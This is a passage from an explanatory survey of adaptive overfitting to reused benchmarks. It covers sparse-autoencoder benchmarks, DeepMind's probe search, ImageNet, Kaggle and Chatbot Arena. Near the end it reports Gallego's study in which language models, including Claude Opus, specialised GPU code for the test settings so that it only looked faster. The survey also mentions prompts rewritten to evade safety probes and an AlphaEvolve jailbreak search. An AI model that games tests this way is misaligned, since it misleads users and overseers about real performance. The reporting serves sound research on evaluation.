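The failure at 0.3 is more informative, but it has two possible causes. Repeated tuning may have picked a value that suits the quirks of one artificial model. Or real activations may differ so much from artificial ones that even a value chosen in advance on SynthSAEBench would have failed, which would be a change of population and not overfitting. Testing the design on a new artificial model with slightly different settings could distinguish the two causes. If the design kept its lead there and still failed on real models, the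 artificial data would be more likely to be the problem.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a "controlled lower-bound test", meaning that a design should at least work when the features really are directions that add together. By that standard, Claude's design has passed a necessary test.

### A second agent and an objection

A commenter on the post had run almost the same experiment two weeks earlier, with a group of Claude agents, and had reached an F1 of 0.989 by a different route. Their method leaves training alone and removes doubtful latents afterwards. For each active latent $i$, with direction $d_i$ and activation $a_i$, it calculates

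$$p_i = (x - \hat{x}) \cdot d_i + a_i\,\|d_i\|^2$$

This measures how much of the direction would be left unexplained if the latent were switched off. If that amount is close to zero, the other latents already account for the direction, and the method sets the latent to zero. In the example above, "wolf" scores exactly 0 after the first pass and drops out, while "dog" scores 0.75 and stays. The method removes about a third of active latents.

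An F1 of 0.989 is higher than the 0.97 achieved by classifiers with access to the labels, so 0.97 was not a ceiling. Each classifier detects one feature in isolation, whereas the refinement accounts for what the other latents have already explained. Two searches found different ways to beat 0.88, which suggests there was real room for improvement on this artificial model. But both used the same model, and the commenter had not tried the refinement on SAEBench, so the second result does not show that either method works elsewhere.

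Another commenter, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper on probes for Gemini, objected that this kind of work optimizes directly against the evaluation. Because an AI system can try far more ideas than a person can, the commenter suspected that many of the reported gains were noise. They cited Andrej Karpathy's automated search for better language model training, in which the last "improvement" was a change of random seed. The DeepMind team had instead reported its main results on a separate test set.

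Chanin largely agreed, saying there was probably a lot of "hillclimbing noise" in the Claude experiment too, and warned against assuming that the changes would help on real models. But Chanin thought the method could still be worthwhile even if 90% of its output was noise, as long as the rest contained a real insight. That is a reasonable defence of automated search as a source of ideas, but it doesn't show that the final F1 of 0.97 reflects a better design, because the search and the score used the same benchmark.

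### Changing the artificial model

To check whether Claude had fitted its design too closely to one artificial model, Chanin planned to build a set of models with different properties and repeat the tuning on them. Commenters had suggested varying the correlations between features and the distribution of firing rates, then checking whether the best settings for one model still worked on another. One commenter proposed asking a second Claude to find conditions under which the new designs break. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had released code for building custom artificial models alongside the benchmark.

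A later paper, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), did vary the number of dimensions. It tests a training method called BeFOND on artificial activations with between 256 and 1,536 dimensions, keeping the number of features at 16,384 and the number of latents at 4,096. With fewer dimensions, the same features have to overlap more. The typical cosine similarity between two random directions is about 0.06 in 256 dimensions and 0.03 in 1,536. Varying this overlap could reveal a badly chosen $\eta$, but the paper tested a different method and did not vary the number of features or the rule for their firing rates.

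Firing rates can strongly affect how many features a method recovers. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment that tested Group Bias Adaptation, a training method that steers latents towards chosen firing frequencies, on 128 artificial features. The method recovered every feature when the chosen frequencies covered the true ones, but only 3.9% when they didn't. TopK was also sensitive to its settings, recovering 98.4% of features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. These are toy models, and Claude's changes may be more robust. Still, the results show that a design can recover every feature in one artificial model and almost none in another that differs in a single respect.

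### 2,500 probe designs for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's search for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens, missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, probably because so much harmless text diluted the signal.

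The team gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model rewrites programs. AlphaEvolve scores each new program and gives the best ones to the language model as examples for the next round. Starting from the attention probe, it generated and scored about 2,500 designs in one run. The search had access to errors on validation data, and the team kept a test set of different prompts for its final comparisons.

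Kramár and colleagues plotted the validation and test error of the best design found so far at each point in the run. Test error fell along with validation error, and by the end the search had closed about half the gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. But they believe a large early drop came from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happen to do better on their particular weighting of errors. In their main results, the AlphaEvolve designs also beat the attention probe by less than one would expect from the curves.

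Choosing the best of so many designs can make it look much better than it is. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 3.5 standard deviations better than average by chance.

The team's figures on random seeds show how much luck there was to climb. For the final comparison they trained each design 100 times with different seeds, chose the run with the lowest validation error, and reported that run's test error. They also recorded the test error of the run with median validation error, and of the run that happened to do best on the test set:

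| Design | Median run | Chosen run | Luckiest run on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe (starting point) | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AlphaEvolve, early in the search | 3.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of the search | about 3% | 2.5% | under 2% |

The luckiest run of the starting design beat the chosen run of the final design, so changing the seed alone could alter the error by more than the whole search did. In a median run, the early AlphaEvolve design was hardly better than the probe it started from, which fits the team's view that much of the early progress was luck.

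The later progress looks more solid. Between the early and final designs, test error fell for both the median run and the chosen run. If the search had mainly been fitting the validation data by then, test error should have levelled off or risen. When the team resampled the training runs, the final design beat the attention probe more than 96% of the time. A good explanation for the improvement is that AlphaEvolve's designs pick out the strongest signals across the tokens instead of averaging them. The final design missed only 5% of attacks in long prompts.

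The test was also least independent there. Kramár and colleagues disclose that the search received feedback on some long-context data that the rest of the paper uses only for testing. Results were mixed on two kinds of attack that were not used in the search. The share of missed attacks fell from 43% to 28% for prompts that another AI had rewritten to evade detection, but rose from 2% to 11% for known jailbreaks, which are standard tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

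The final design also did well on public datasets with a different model, Gemma-2 9B, which the team cites as evidence that this contamination was minor. But the attention probe had the same median score there, 0.983, on a scale where 1 means that the probe ranks every positive example above every negative one. These datasets don't contain very long prompts, so the results can't confirm or refute the advantage that the search found, but they do suggest that the new design isn't a better probe in general.

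The team also chose different kinds of prompts for the validation and test sets, to see how well probes work on unfamiliar input. This is sensible for deployment, but it means that a gap between the two curves could come from lucky seeds, from fitting the validation prompts, or from the difference in prompt type, and the curves don't show how much each contributed.

The same team had a faulty metric in a related search that used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreak prompts. Some prompts were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scoring program counted the missing responses as successes. The team fixed this by changing the scoring rule.

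### A final test that the search can't see

In October 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released an automated research system that separates tuning from testing more strictly. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how several coding agents work in parallel, each proposing a hypothesis, testing it and sharing what it learned. A search evaluation ranks the candidates, and a separate final evaluation scores the winner after the search ends.

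One of their test tasks was to improve a TopK SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, nearly the same setting as SAEBench's main comparison:

| | Search evaluation | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and layers | Two models, one layer each | The same |
| Target L0 | 32 and 128 | The same |
| Text | One set of documents | A separate set of documents |
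| Training tokens per SAE | About 1 million | About 2 million |
| Random seeds | 1 | At least 2 |
| Extra metrics | None | Sparse probing and TPP |

For the final evaluation, the winning design was trained from scratch. The agents aimed for lower reconstruction error than the better of two reference designs, TopK and BatchTopK, trained on the same tokens. The rules also required that the language model's predictions not get noticeably worse and that at least 5% of latents be in use. To support a claim of improvement, a design had to win for both models, both sparsity levels and every seed.

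Lange and colleagues ran the task with 14 combinations of AI model and agent software, each with 20 rounds of ideas. They describe in detail one winning design from a run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its encoder makes two rounds of selection based on what remains unexplained, then applies four learned refinement steps. On the final evaluation, its reconstruction error was 28.8% to 53.8% lower than the reference designs'.

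A reduction this large on new documents and seeds is unlikely to be an artefact of 20 rounds of tuning on the old ones. But the design took about 40 times as long to train, so some of the gain may come from more computation. The team also chose which of 14 runs to describe, first by the score an AI reviewer gave each run's paper and then by final performance. Reviewer scores tended to be higher for runs with better final results, so both criteria favoured runs that did well on the final test, though choosing among 14 runs could hardly produce an effect this large.

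The greater concern is the metric, because a search that rewards reconstruction would favour designs that reconstruct well whether or not they find better features. The winning encoder takes the idea behind LISTA much further, and in Chanin's experiments, using more than three corrections raised explained variance but worsened the match with the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which also select latents by what remains unexplained, had the same problem on SynthSAEBench. On the final evaluation, a TPP score got worse, and Lange and colleagues conclude that the better reconstruction doesn't establish better interpretability. The drop is weak evidence because TPP is so unreliable, but it gives no reason to think the features improved.

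The strict separation showed that the gain in reconstruction held on new text, but it could not test whether reconstruction was the right thing to improve or whether the design would do as well on a third language model.

In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), an AI agent has to find the one latent, out of 131,072 in a ready-made dictionary, that best represents a given concept in Gemma-2-9B. This benchmark also hides its test texts until the agent has submitted its answer. The texts include near misses, such as an English text about Portuguese when the concept is the Portuguese language. The agent can't adjust its answer to the test, but its developers can still run the benchmark, change the agent and run it again, which would make the hidden texts a reused test set.

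### Designs by human researchers

Researchers who design SAEs by hand can overfit a benchmark too, even if no single team runs hundreds of experiments. In the introduction to the audit, Chanin explains that each paper makes a small change to the SAE design and supports it with scores on the same proxy metrics, and that later papers build on whichever variant scored best. The field then behaves a little like one long search in which each paper is a round, and nobody knows how many unpublished attempts went into each round.

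Published comparisons are often less one-sided than that description might suggest. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces two designs meant to make the learned dictionary statistically identifiable, meaning roughly that the data allow only one right answer. On SAEBench, with Pythia-160M, the stronger of the two had the smallest effect on the language model's predictions and beat TopK on TPP. TopK did better on sparse probing, though the paper calls the difference marginal, and TopK also did well on SCR. The paper suggests that SCR may favour TopK because the test sets latents to zero, and zero clearly means "absent" in a TopK dictionary.

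If the team had tuned hard on all four metrics, it would probably have a clearer improvement to report. So this looks more like a comparison that SAEBench can't settle than like overfitting. Chanin's audit rejects two of the four metrics, and noise could easily produce the marginal difference in sparse probing.

BatchTopK has a similar record. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, it reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed when measured by Gemma-2-2B's predictions. Matryoshka has a clearer lead on SAEBench, although its ranking varies across studies using SynthSAEBench. None of these comparisons shows whether repeated tuning on SAEBench inflated any scores.

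### The missing comparison

Measuring adaptive overfitting directly requires scoring both early and heavily tuned designs on the old test material and on new material of the same kind. None of the automated searches did this. Chanin's real-model test changed the metrics as well as the source of the activations. Kramár and colleagues came closest by tracking validation and test error throughout their search, but their two datasets contained different kinds of prompts. Lange and colleagues used new documents of the same kind, but for the winning SAE they report only its final gain over the reference designs, not its gain during the search.

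Half of the material needed to test for overfitting to SAEBench already exists. Karvonen and colleagues published the 252 SAEs they trained, and Zhang and Wang later scored all of them with a new metric. A new metric can't reveal overfitting to the old test items, because it measures something different from the original score. But the same SAEs would make a good control group for a fresh set of sparse probing tasks, because they date from around the benchmark's release, before other teams had much chance to tune their designs on it. The original sparse probing evaluation takes about three minutes per SAE after set-up, so scoring all 252 on a new set of the same size would take roughly 13 hours. The comparison would also need the later designs that teams developed while tracking SAEBench scores, ideally with a record of how many variants each team tried.

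## What happened to other heavily reused test sets?

Researchers have compared early designs with heavily tuned ones for image classifiers and machine learning competitions, but not yet for sparse autoencoders. Reusing a test set usually did much less damage than the theory allows. The exceptions involve small or noisy tests, developers who publish only their best score, and software that can recognise the test settings.

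### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years. They all scored their models on the same test images, and many adjusted their settings in response to the scores. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. Two of them took the role of the students who had labelled CIFAR-10.

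They then scored models from a decade of research, including some methods older than the neural networks that took over the field. Every model did worse on the new images. The last column of this table is a calculation from their figures, explained below:

| Model | Old images | New images | Drop in points | Shift on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features (pre-neural method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
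| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (pre-neural method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. With $\hat S$ for a measured score and $S$ for a true one, the split is

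$$\hat S_{\text{old}} - \hat S_{\text{new}} = (\hat S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{old}}) + (S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}}) + (S_{\text{new}} - \hat S_{\text{new}})$$

Reuse can inflate the first bracket. The second is the difference between the two populations of images. The third is sampling error in the new test set. With 10,000 images, that error is at most about 1 point either way, which is far too small to explain an 11-point drop.

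Comparing many models helps separate the first two bracketed terms. If reuse caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because they followed more rounds of tuning on the old images.

Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. On a fitted line, each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images came with 1.69 extra points on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76). For ImageNet, the slope was 1.11 (1.07 to 1.19). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had found the same pattern a year earlier in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, where accuracy dropped by 4–10%, with smaller drops for newer models.

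A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with 98% accuracy has few points to lose. The last column of the table corrects for this by converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, where 50% is the middle and 84% is one standard deviation above it, and subtracting the new position from the old. On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the pre-neural method moved by the same amount. This would happen if the new images were harder by a fixed amount for every model. Such a shift would also produce a slope above 1, because it lowers accuracy by fewer points near the top.

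On ImageNet the shift rises slightly, from about 0.32 for the oldest methods to 0.36 for the best model. If adaptive overfitting caused that whole rise, it would account for roughly 1.5 of the best model's 10.7 lost points. So the replication rules out reuse as the main cause of the loss, but not as a small contributor. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, which again suggests that the image population changed.

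Rankings hardly changed between the old and new ImageNet images. AlexNet came 64th on both. The top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but they were only 0.4 points apart on the old images and tied at 72.2% on the new ones. After a decade of reuse, a ten-point lead on ImageNet was still trustworthy, but a half-point lead was too small to trust even without overfitting.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

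When a test set is rebuilt, there is always some doubt about whether the new examples come from the same population as the old ones. Kaggle mostly avoids this problem because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only the public score until the deadline, and the private score decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

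The most detailed results are for the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In all but one of them, a line fitted to public and private scores lay close to the diagonal, so gains on the public part generally carried over to the private part. The paper then looks more closely at the top 10% of submissions, which contestants had probably adapted most to the public examples. These are the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions:

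| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Public score of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | Close to the private score |
| Insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | About 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | About 1 point too low |
| Product photographs | 5,859 | 530,455 | Close to the private score |

A boosting attack with 35,247 submissions on 249,344 yes-or-no items would produce a gap of about 12 points, but the voting competition had no gap close to that size.

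There were still traces of overfitting. For each submission, the meta-analysis calculates how often a purely random split of the test set would produce a public-private gap at least as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among each team's first attempt, which is the order adaptive reuse would produce. But these gaps were tiny, and with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance.

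Five of the 34 competitions had a larger average gap, with public scores more than about 2 points too high. One had a split that wasn't really random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Of the other three, one had only 90 public examples, and two had only 209 and 100 private examples. The meta-analysis treats all five as outliers rather than as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where reuse should have made it grow.

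That is a fair reading, but it means the headline result applies mainly to large test sets. In a tiny test set, luck can move everyone's public score up or down together. In all four competitions with small samples, public scores were too high, as overfitting would make them. Chance alone would produce this one time in sixteen, so overfitting may have contributed, but the data can't settle it. The paper suggests a minimum of 10,000 test examples as protection, but the number of examples can be misleading when many come from the same person. The competition with seven people had 4,000 recordings, which give little evidence of whether a method would work on someone new.

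*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a later and looser survey of fifteen years of the platform, also concluded that contestants' models generalise well on average.

### Leaders who slipped

The best-documented case of overfitting on Kaggle is the 2014 Higgs boson competition, in which close to 2,000 people tried to identify simulated particle collisions that had produced a Higgs boson. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) reports that Luboš Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard, using a partly automatic procedure to adjust its parameters and raise its public score.

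The scoring rule made this easier than on most tests. A contestant chose which collisions to keep, and the score estimated how statistically convincing a discovery based on them would be:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{2\left[(s+b+10)\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s}{b+10}\right) - s\right]}$$

Here $s$ is the weighted number of true Higgs events among those kept, and $b$ is the weighted number of other events, called background. The score is roughly $s/\sqrt{b}$, so it rewards a strict selection that keeps few background events. It therefore depends heavily on a small part of the test set, and changing a few events near the cut-off can affect it. When the organisers plotted score against strictness, the curve for Motl's team had a sharp peak on the public events and none on the private ones.

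The top ten scores were close together, so a fall of seven places may have been a small drop in score, and noise alone can reshuffle a ranking that tight. In this case, though, the missing peak and the team's own account make reuse the likely cause. The winner, Gábor Melis, had a much flatter curve on the public events and credited careful cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back parts of the training data for checking.

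The organisers later released all 818,238 events with their labels, so no private test set remained. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin think most later claims to have beaten the winning score of 3.81 by a wide margin result from overtraining.

MS MARCO, a Microsoft benchmark for search engines, is a more ambiguous example. It limited each group to two submissions a month, only one of which could be a minor variation on earlier work. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, tested the stability of its document-ranking leaderboard by randomly resampling the 5,793 public queries 1,000 times. The leader stayed first in 91% of the samples. But on 45 private queries that had never counted towards the leaderboard, the leader's expected place was third or fourth with the usual kind of labels, and fifth or sixth with more thorough ones.

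Resampling the public queries could not have revealed this, because every resample draws from the same queries the groups had been reacting to. However, 45 queries are too few to rank close competitors reliably, and any leader chosen for its high score will tend to do slightly worse on new queries. The top run also came from an institution that had made only two submissions, while the most active institution had made twelve.

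Craswell and colleagues worry more about overfitting across groups. Teams share code and ideas, adopt whatever has scored well, and combine the best parts of each other's work. The field as a whole may therefore tune to the same queries even if each team submits only a few times. Counting submissions per team would not reveal this, in SAE research or here.

The organisers of ARC Prize, a competition in which programs solve small visual puzzles from a few examples, have warned about heavy reuse of a small test, after reporting some 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Even if contestants had fixed all 10,000 programs in advance, the bound for a fixed list would allow the least accurate score to be off by 25 points. Keeping the tasks private doesn't remove the risk of overfitting, because contestants still see the scores. But the number of scores shows only that overfitting was possible,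 and contestants learn much less from a blind guess at a puzzle's answer than from one on a yes-or-no item.

### The best of 27 private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns millions of these votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the separate image leaderboard.

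Publishing only the best of many ratings can overstate a model's quality, an effect known as the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting the same model twice. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The error margins were about 21 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, yet a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained four places.

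Some of the winner's lead is usually real, because the variants do differ. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the votes add noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is, on average,

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The margins on the two identical copies imply a $\sigma$ of about 11 points. If 27 variants were all equally good, the top scorer would appear about 22 points above average by luck alone. If $\tau$, the spread in the variants' true quality, were also 11, the top scorer would appear about 31 points above average. Half of that lead would be real, and only that half would remain after new votes.

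The size of the distortion is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their two estimates are inconsistent: a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and a gain of about 50 points from twenty. They had no access to the ratings of Meta's private variants. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, as they disclose. The leaderboard's organisers disputed the charge of unfairness and invited all developers to submit more models for testing.

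Reporting the best of 27 variants becomes adaptive reuse only if the developer builds later variants in response to earlier votes. Meta may have done that, but the number of variants doesn't show whether it did. Publishing all 27 ratings would let readers correct for the selection of the best one, but it wouldn't undo a series of design choices that had gradually come to suit Arena's voters.

Arena has no fixed list of prompts to overfit, since visitors write new ones every day. A developer can still tune a model to the kinds of prompts visitors write and the kinds of answers they like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This isn't adaptive overfitting, because the gain would carry over to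 new Arena prompts.

### When software does the searching

An automated search that selects programs only by their test results can keep a trick that works only on the test. Gallego (2026) studied this in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, an August 2026 paper in which three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) rewrote programs for graphics chips. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model rewrote the best program so far, and the new version replaced it if it ran faster on a few test settings and still gave correct answers. Gallego then ran the final winner once on a setting the search had not used.

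In 53 of the 65 searches, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the settings used in the search. Sixteen of those 53, or 30%, failed to carry the gain over:

| Reason for the failure | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the particular test settings | 9 | 8.1 times as fast on the test settings, 0.9 times on the new one |
| Wrong answers on the new setting | 2 | 36.5 times as fast on the test settings |
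| General strategy suited only the test data | 3 | 6.9 times as fast on evenly spread data, no gain on skewed data |
| No room left for improvement | 2 | 1.4 times as fast on small inputs, no gain on a large one |

In the first example, a cryptographic task, every test setting used the value 2 for one parameter. Claude Opus added a separate fast route for that value and described it as "the benchmark case". The new setting used 3, so the program took a slower route that the search had never optimised. Nobody had asked the models to exploit the benchmark, but the search rewarded speed on a few settings, and programs with special code for those settings were faster.

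Checking the code for suspicious conditions would catch many of these programs but not all. One had no special code path for the test settings. Its rewritten subroutine ran twice as fast in the context the search measured, but in another context it slowed the program to a third of its original speed.

Gallego also adapts the tree argument to show how little a few settings can guarantee. If the search learns only whether each new program beat the old one, $k$ rounds can lead to at most about $2^{k+1}$ different programs. With $N$ independent settings and a range $B$ of possible scores, the measured score overstates the true one by no more than

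$$B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

except with probability $\beta$. For ten rounds, three settings and a 5% risk, this comes to 1.33 times the whole range of scores, so it guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings.

The 30% figure is rough. Gallego used one chip and ran each combination of task and model once, and two of the sixteen failures were harmless. Some of the new settings also changed the problem substantially, such as by using a different kind of arithmetic, so they aren't new samples from the same narrow population. But the task descriptions required programs that work for any setting, and a program that slows down when one parameter goes from 2 to 3 doesn't meet that requirement.

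Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the final setting, and some models wrote special code for that setting too. Their programs passed the final check, so the failure rate understates how often models tuned for specific settings. When Gallego repeated these tasks without the information, the models no longer wrote special code based on it. On one task, the speed of GPT-5.5's program on the final setting fell from 2.3 times the starting speed to 0.7 times.

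Other automated searches turned out better. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent to choose its next experiment using only the easily obtained scores available during its work. They graded the finished result with a separate evaluation hidden from the agent. Training on the visible scores improved the final grades in all four research areas they tried, including equation discovery and neural network design, although this doesn't tell us how much of each visible gain carried over.

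*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (Witting, Yan and Viering, November 2026) found little adaptive overfitting in automated tuning. The study compared methods for choosing a machine learning algorithm and its settings on 51 prediction tasks. Each method could try 200 of 3,623 ready-made combinations of algorithm and settings per task. Half of the results for each task guided the search, and the other half were used only to judge the final choice. The choices consistently scored slightly better on the first half, but scores on both halves improved together during the search, and none of the methods would have needed to stop early.

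That check is a side result, and its design made severe overfitting unlikely. All 3,623 combinations were fixed before the search began, so the bound for a fixed list holds regardless of the order in which they were tried. In contrast, Gallego's language models could write a new program after each score, so the candidates were not a fixed list.

### Size, noise and freedom to adapt

The number of scores people have seen is, by itself, a poor predictor of overfitting. Kaggle's speech competition returned nearly eight scores for every public example, yet its leaders did slightly better on the private set than on the public one, while some of Gallego's searches went wrong within fifteen rounds. The ratio of scores to test items matters in theory because it limits how much a searcher could learn, but most contestants trying to build a better model make poor use of that information.

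A larger test set helps when it contains more independent cases. The large Kaggle sets and ImageNet had tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, while the graphics programs were tested on only a handful of settings, however many times each one was timed. Noise makes the best of 27 results look better than it really is, even with no adaptation, and it also gives a tuning procedure like the one in the Higgs competition more chance variation to fit.

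Overfitting also depends on the people or programs doing the search. Kaggle contestants knew that a private score would decide the prize, so fitting the public examples was against their interests. Motl's team did it anyway, using a partly automatic procedure aimed at the public score. But automation alone doesn't explain the bad cases, since Witting and colleagues' searches were fully automatic and were not among them. The graphics programs had much more freedom because they could read the test settings as they ran and behave differently for each one.

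## Why did many reused test sets hold up, and do the reasons carry over?

The test sets for ImageNet and most large Kaggle competitions held up well under heavy reuse, which in theory can ruin a test set. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right. Nobody has tested any of them on sparse autoencoders, so we can only infer how well the same factors would protect a benchmark like SAEBench.

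### Similar models make similar mistakes

The bound for a fixed list treats every design as a separate chance to score well by luck. But if two designs get the same items right and wrong, the second adds almost no new chance. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of models, drawn from 66 ImageNet models, were both right or both wrong on an image. Pairs agreed in this sense on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% for models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors.

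Suppose a team picks the best of forty equally good designs using 1,000 yes-or-no items. If any two designs gave the same answer on 62% of the items, the winner would typically score about 3 percentage points above the average design. If they gave the same answer on 85%, the gap would be about 1.9 points.

The ordinary bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with measured accuracies within 1 point of their true ones. Mania and colleagues showed that accounting for the similarity between models raises this number about fourfold. It rises to about 100 million if we also assume that all the models get a set of easy images right and make unrelated errors on the rest, though this assumption is only roughly true. Tuning produces even more similar models. In an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10, the candidates agreed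 on about 97.5% of images.

Similarity between models can also help when each design depends on earlier scores. A team might have tried an enormous number of designs, but many of them may produce nearly identical models. If a small enough set of representative models covers all the possible designs, the possible gap grows with the fourth root of the number of rounds instead of the square root. This is hard to check, because the possible designs include ones the team would have tried only if the scores had been different.

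Mania and colleagues left open whether other kinds of task show the same similarity. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* provides some indirect evidence by comparing 40 models on two image benchmarks and three small language tasks. In each of 30 repetitions per model, the experimenters drew a new data split, trained 30 random configurations, and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores, and on four of the five benchmarks the inflation was visible with a choice among just three configurations. But the ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

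That reassurance depends on the compared models being tuned equally. According to the study, comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned elsewhere is unfair. SAE comparisons can easily have this problem, since a team may adjust its own design on SAEBench for weeks and then compare it with Matryoshka at its published settings.

Variants of one SAE design probably agree on most texts, because an obviously positive review is easy for all of them to classify. Recording which texts each dictionary's classifier gets right would test this. But the real differences between similar designs are also smaller. Two variants that agree on 97.5% of items can't differ in accuracy by more than 2.5 points. Retraining the same design may change the score by more than the design change did, as happened with sparse probing in Chanin's audit.

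Similarity among the variants also limits only the overfitting that comes from choosing between them. If all forty happen to work better on the professions in the benchmark than on others, their measured lead over an older design will be too large, whichever variant is chosen.

### Many possible answers

On a yes-or-no item, anyone who learns that an answer is wrong also learns the right one. On an item with 1,000 possible labels, a wrong guess rules out only one of them. Feldman and colleagues proved that with $m$ equally likely labels, the possible gap after $k$ submissions is at most of order

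$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n\,m}}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor, as long as $k$ is well below $n/m$. An attacker therefore needs at least about $m$ times as many submissions as on a yes-or-no test to produce the same gap. The best fast attack they found needs about $m^2$ times as many.

They also attacked ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, starting from a model that was right on 75.1% of the images. With 5,200 submissions, an attack that used the model's confidence in each label raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The gain was 1.4 points when they concentrated on the 10,000 images the model was least certain about, and 3.0 points when they also restricted the attack to the model's top two labels for each image. For comparison, the boosting attack would gain about 10 points from 5,200 submissions on 50,000 coin tosses.

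This protection mostly doesn't carry over to SAEBench. Sparse probing uses yes-or-no tasks, which are the easiest to attack, and SCR and TPP also score yes-or-no classifiers. RAVEL is closer to ImageNet, since a language model could answer with many countries or languages.

Losing this protection may not matter much for ordinary tuning, though. Changing a dictionary's learning rate alters thousands of answers at once, and the person doing it can't choose the answer to each item as the attackers do. The loss would matter more for an automated search that can write code to handle particular test texts.

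### Analysts with short memories

The worst-case analyst remembers every score and makes the best possible use of it. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked what happens if analysts behave more like people. One of their models has a recency bias, so that old results gradually lose their influence. If $h$ is what the analyst knows, $a$ is the latest score and $\psi(h,a)$ is what the analyst knows afterwards, the condition is

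$$\|\psi(h,a)-\psi(h',a)\| \le \lambda\,\|h-h'\|, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

When two analysts with different histories see the same new score, the difference between them shrinks by at least a factor of $\lambda$.

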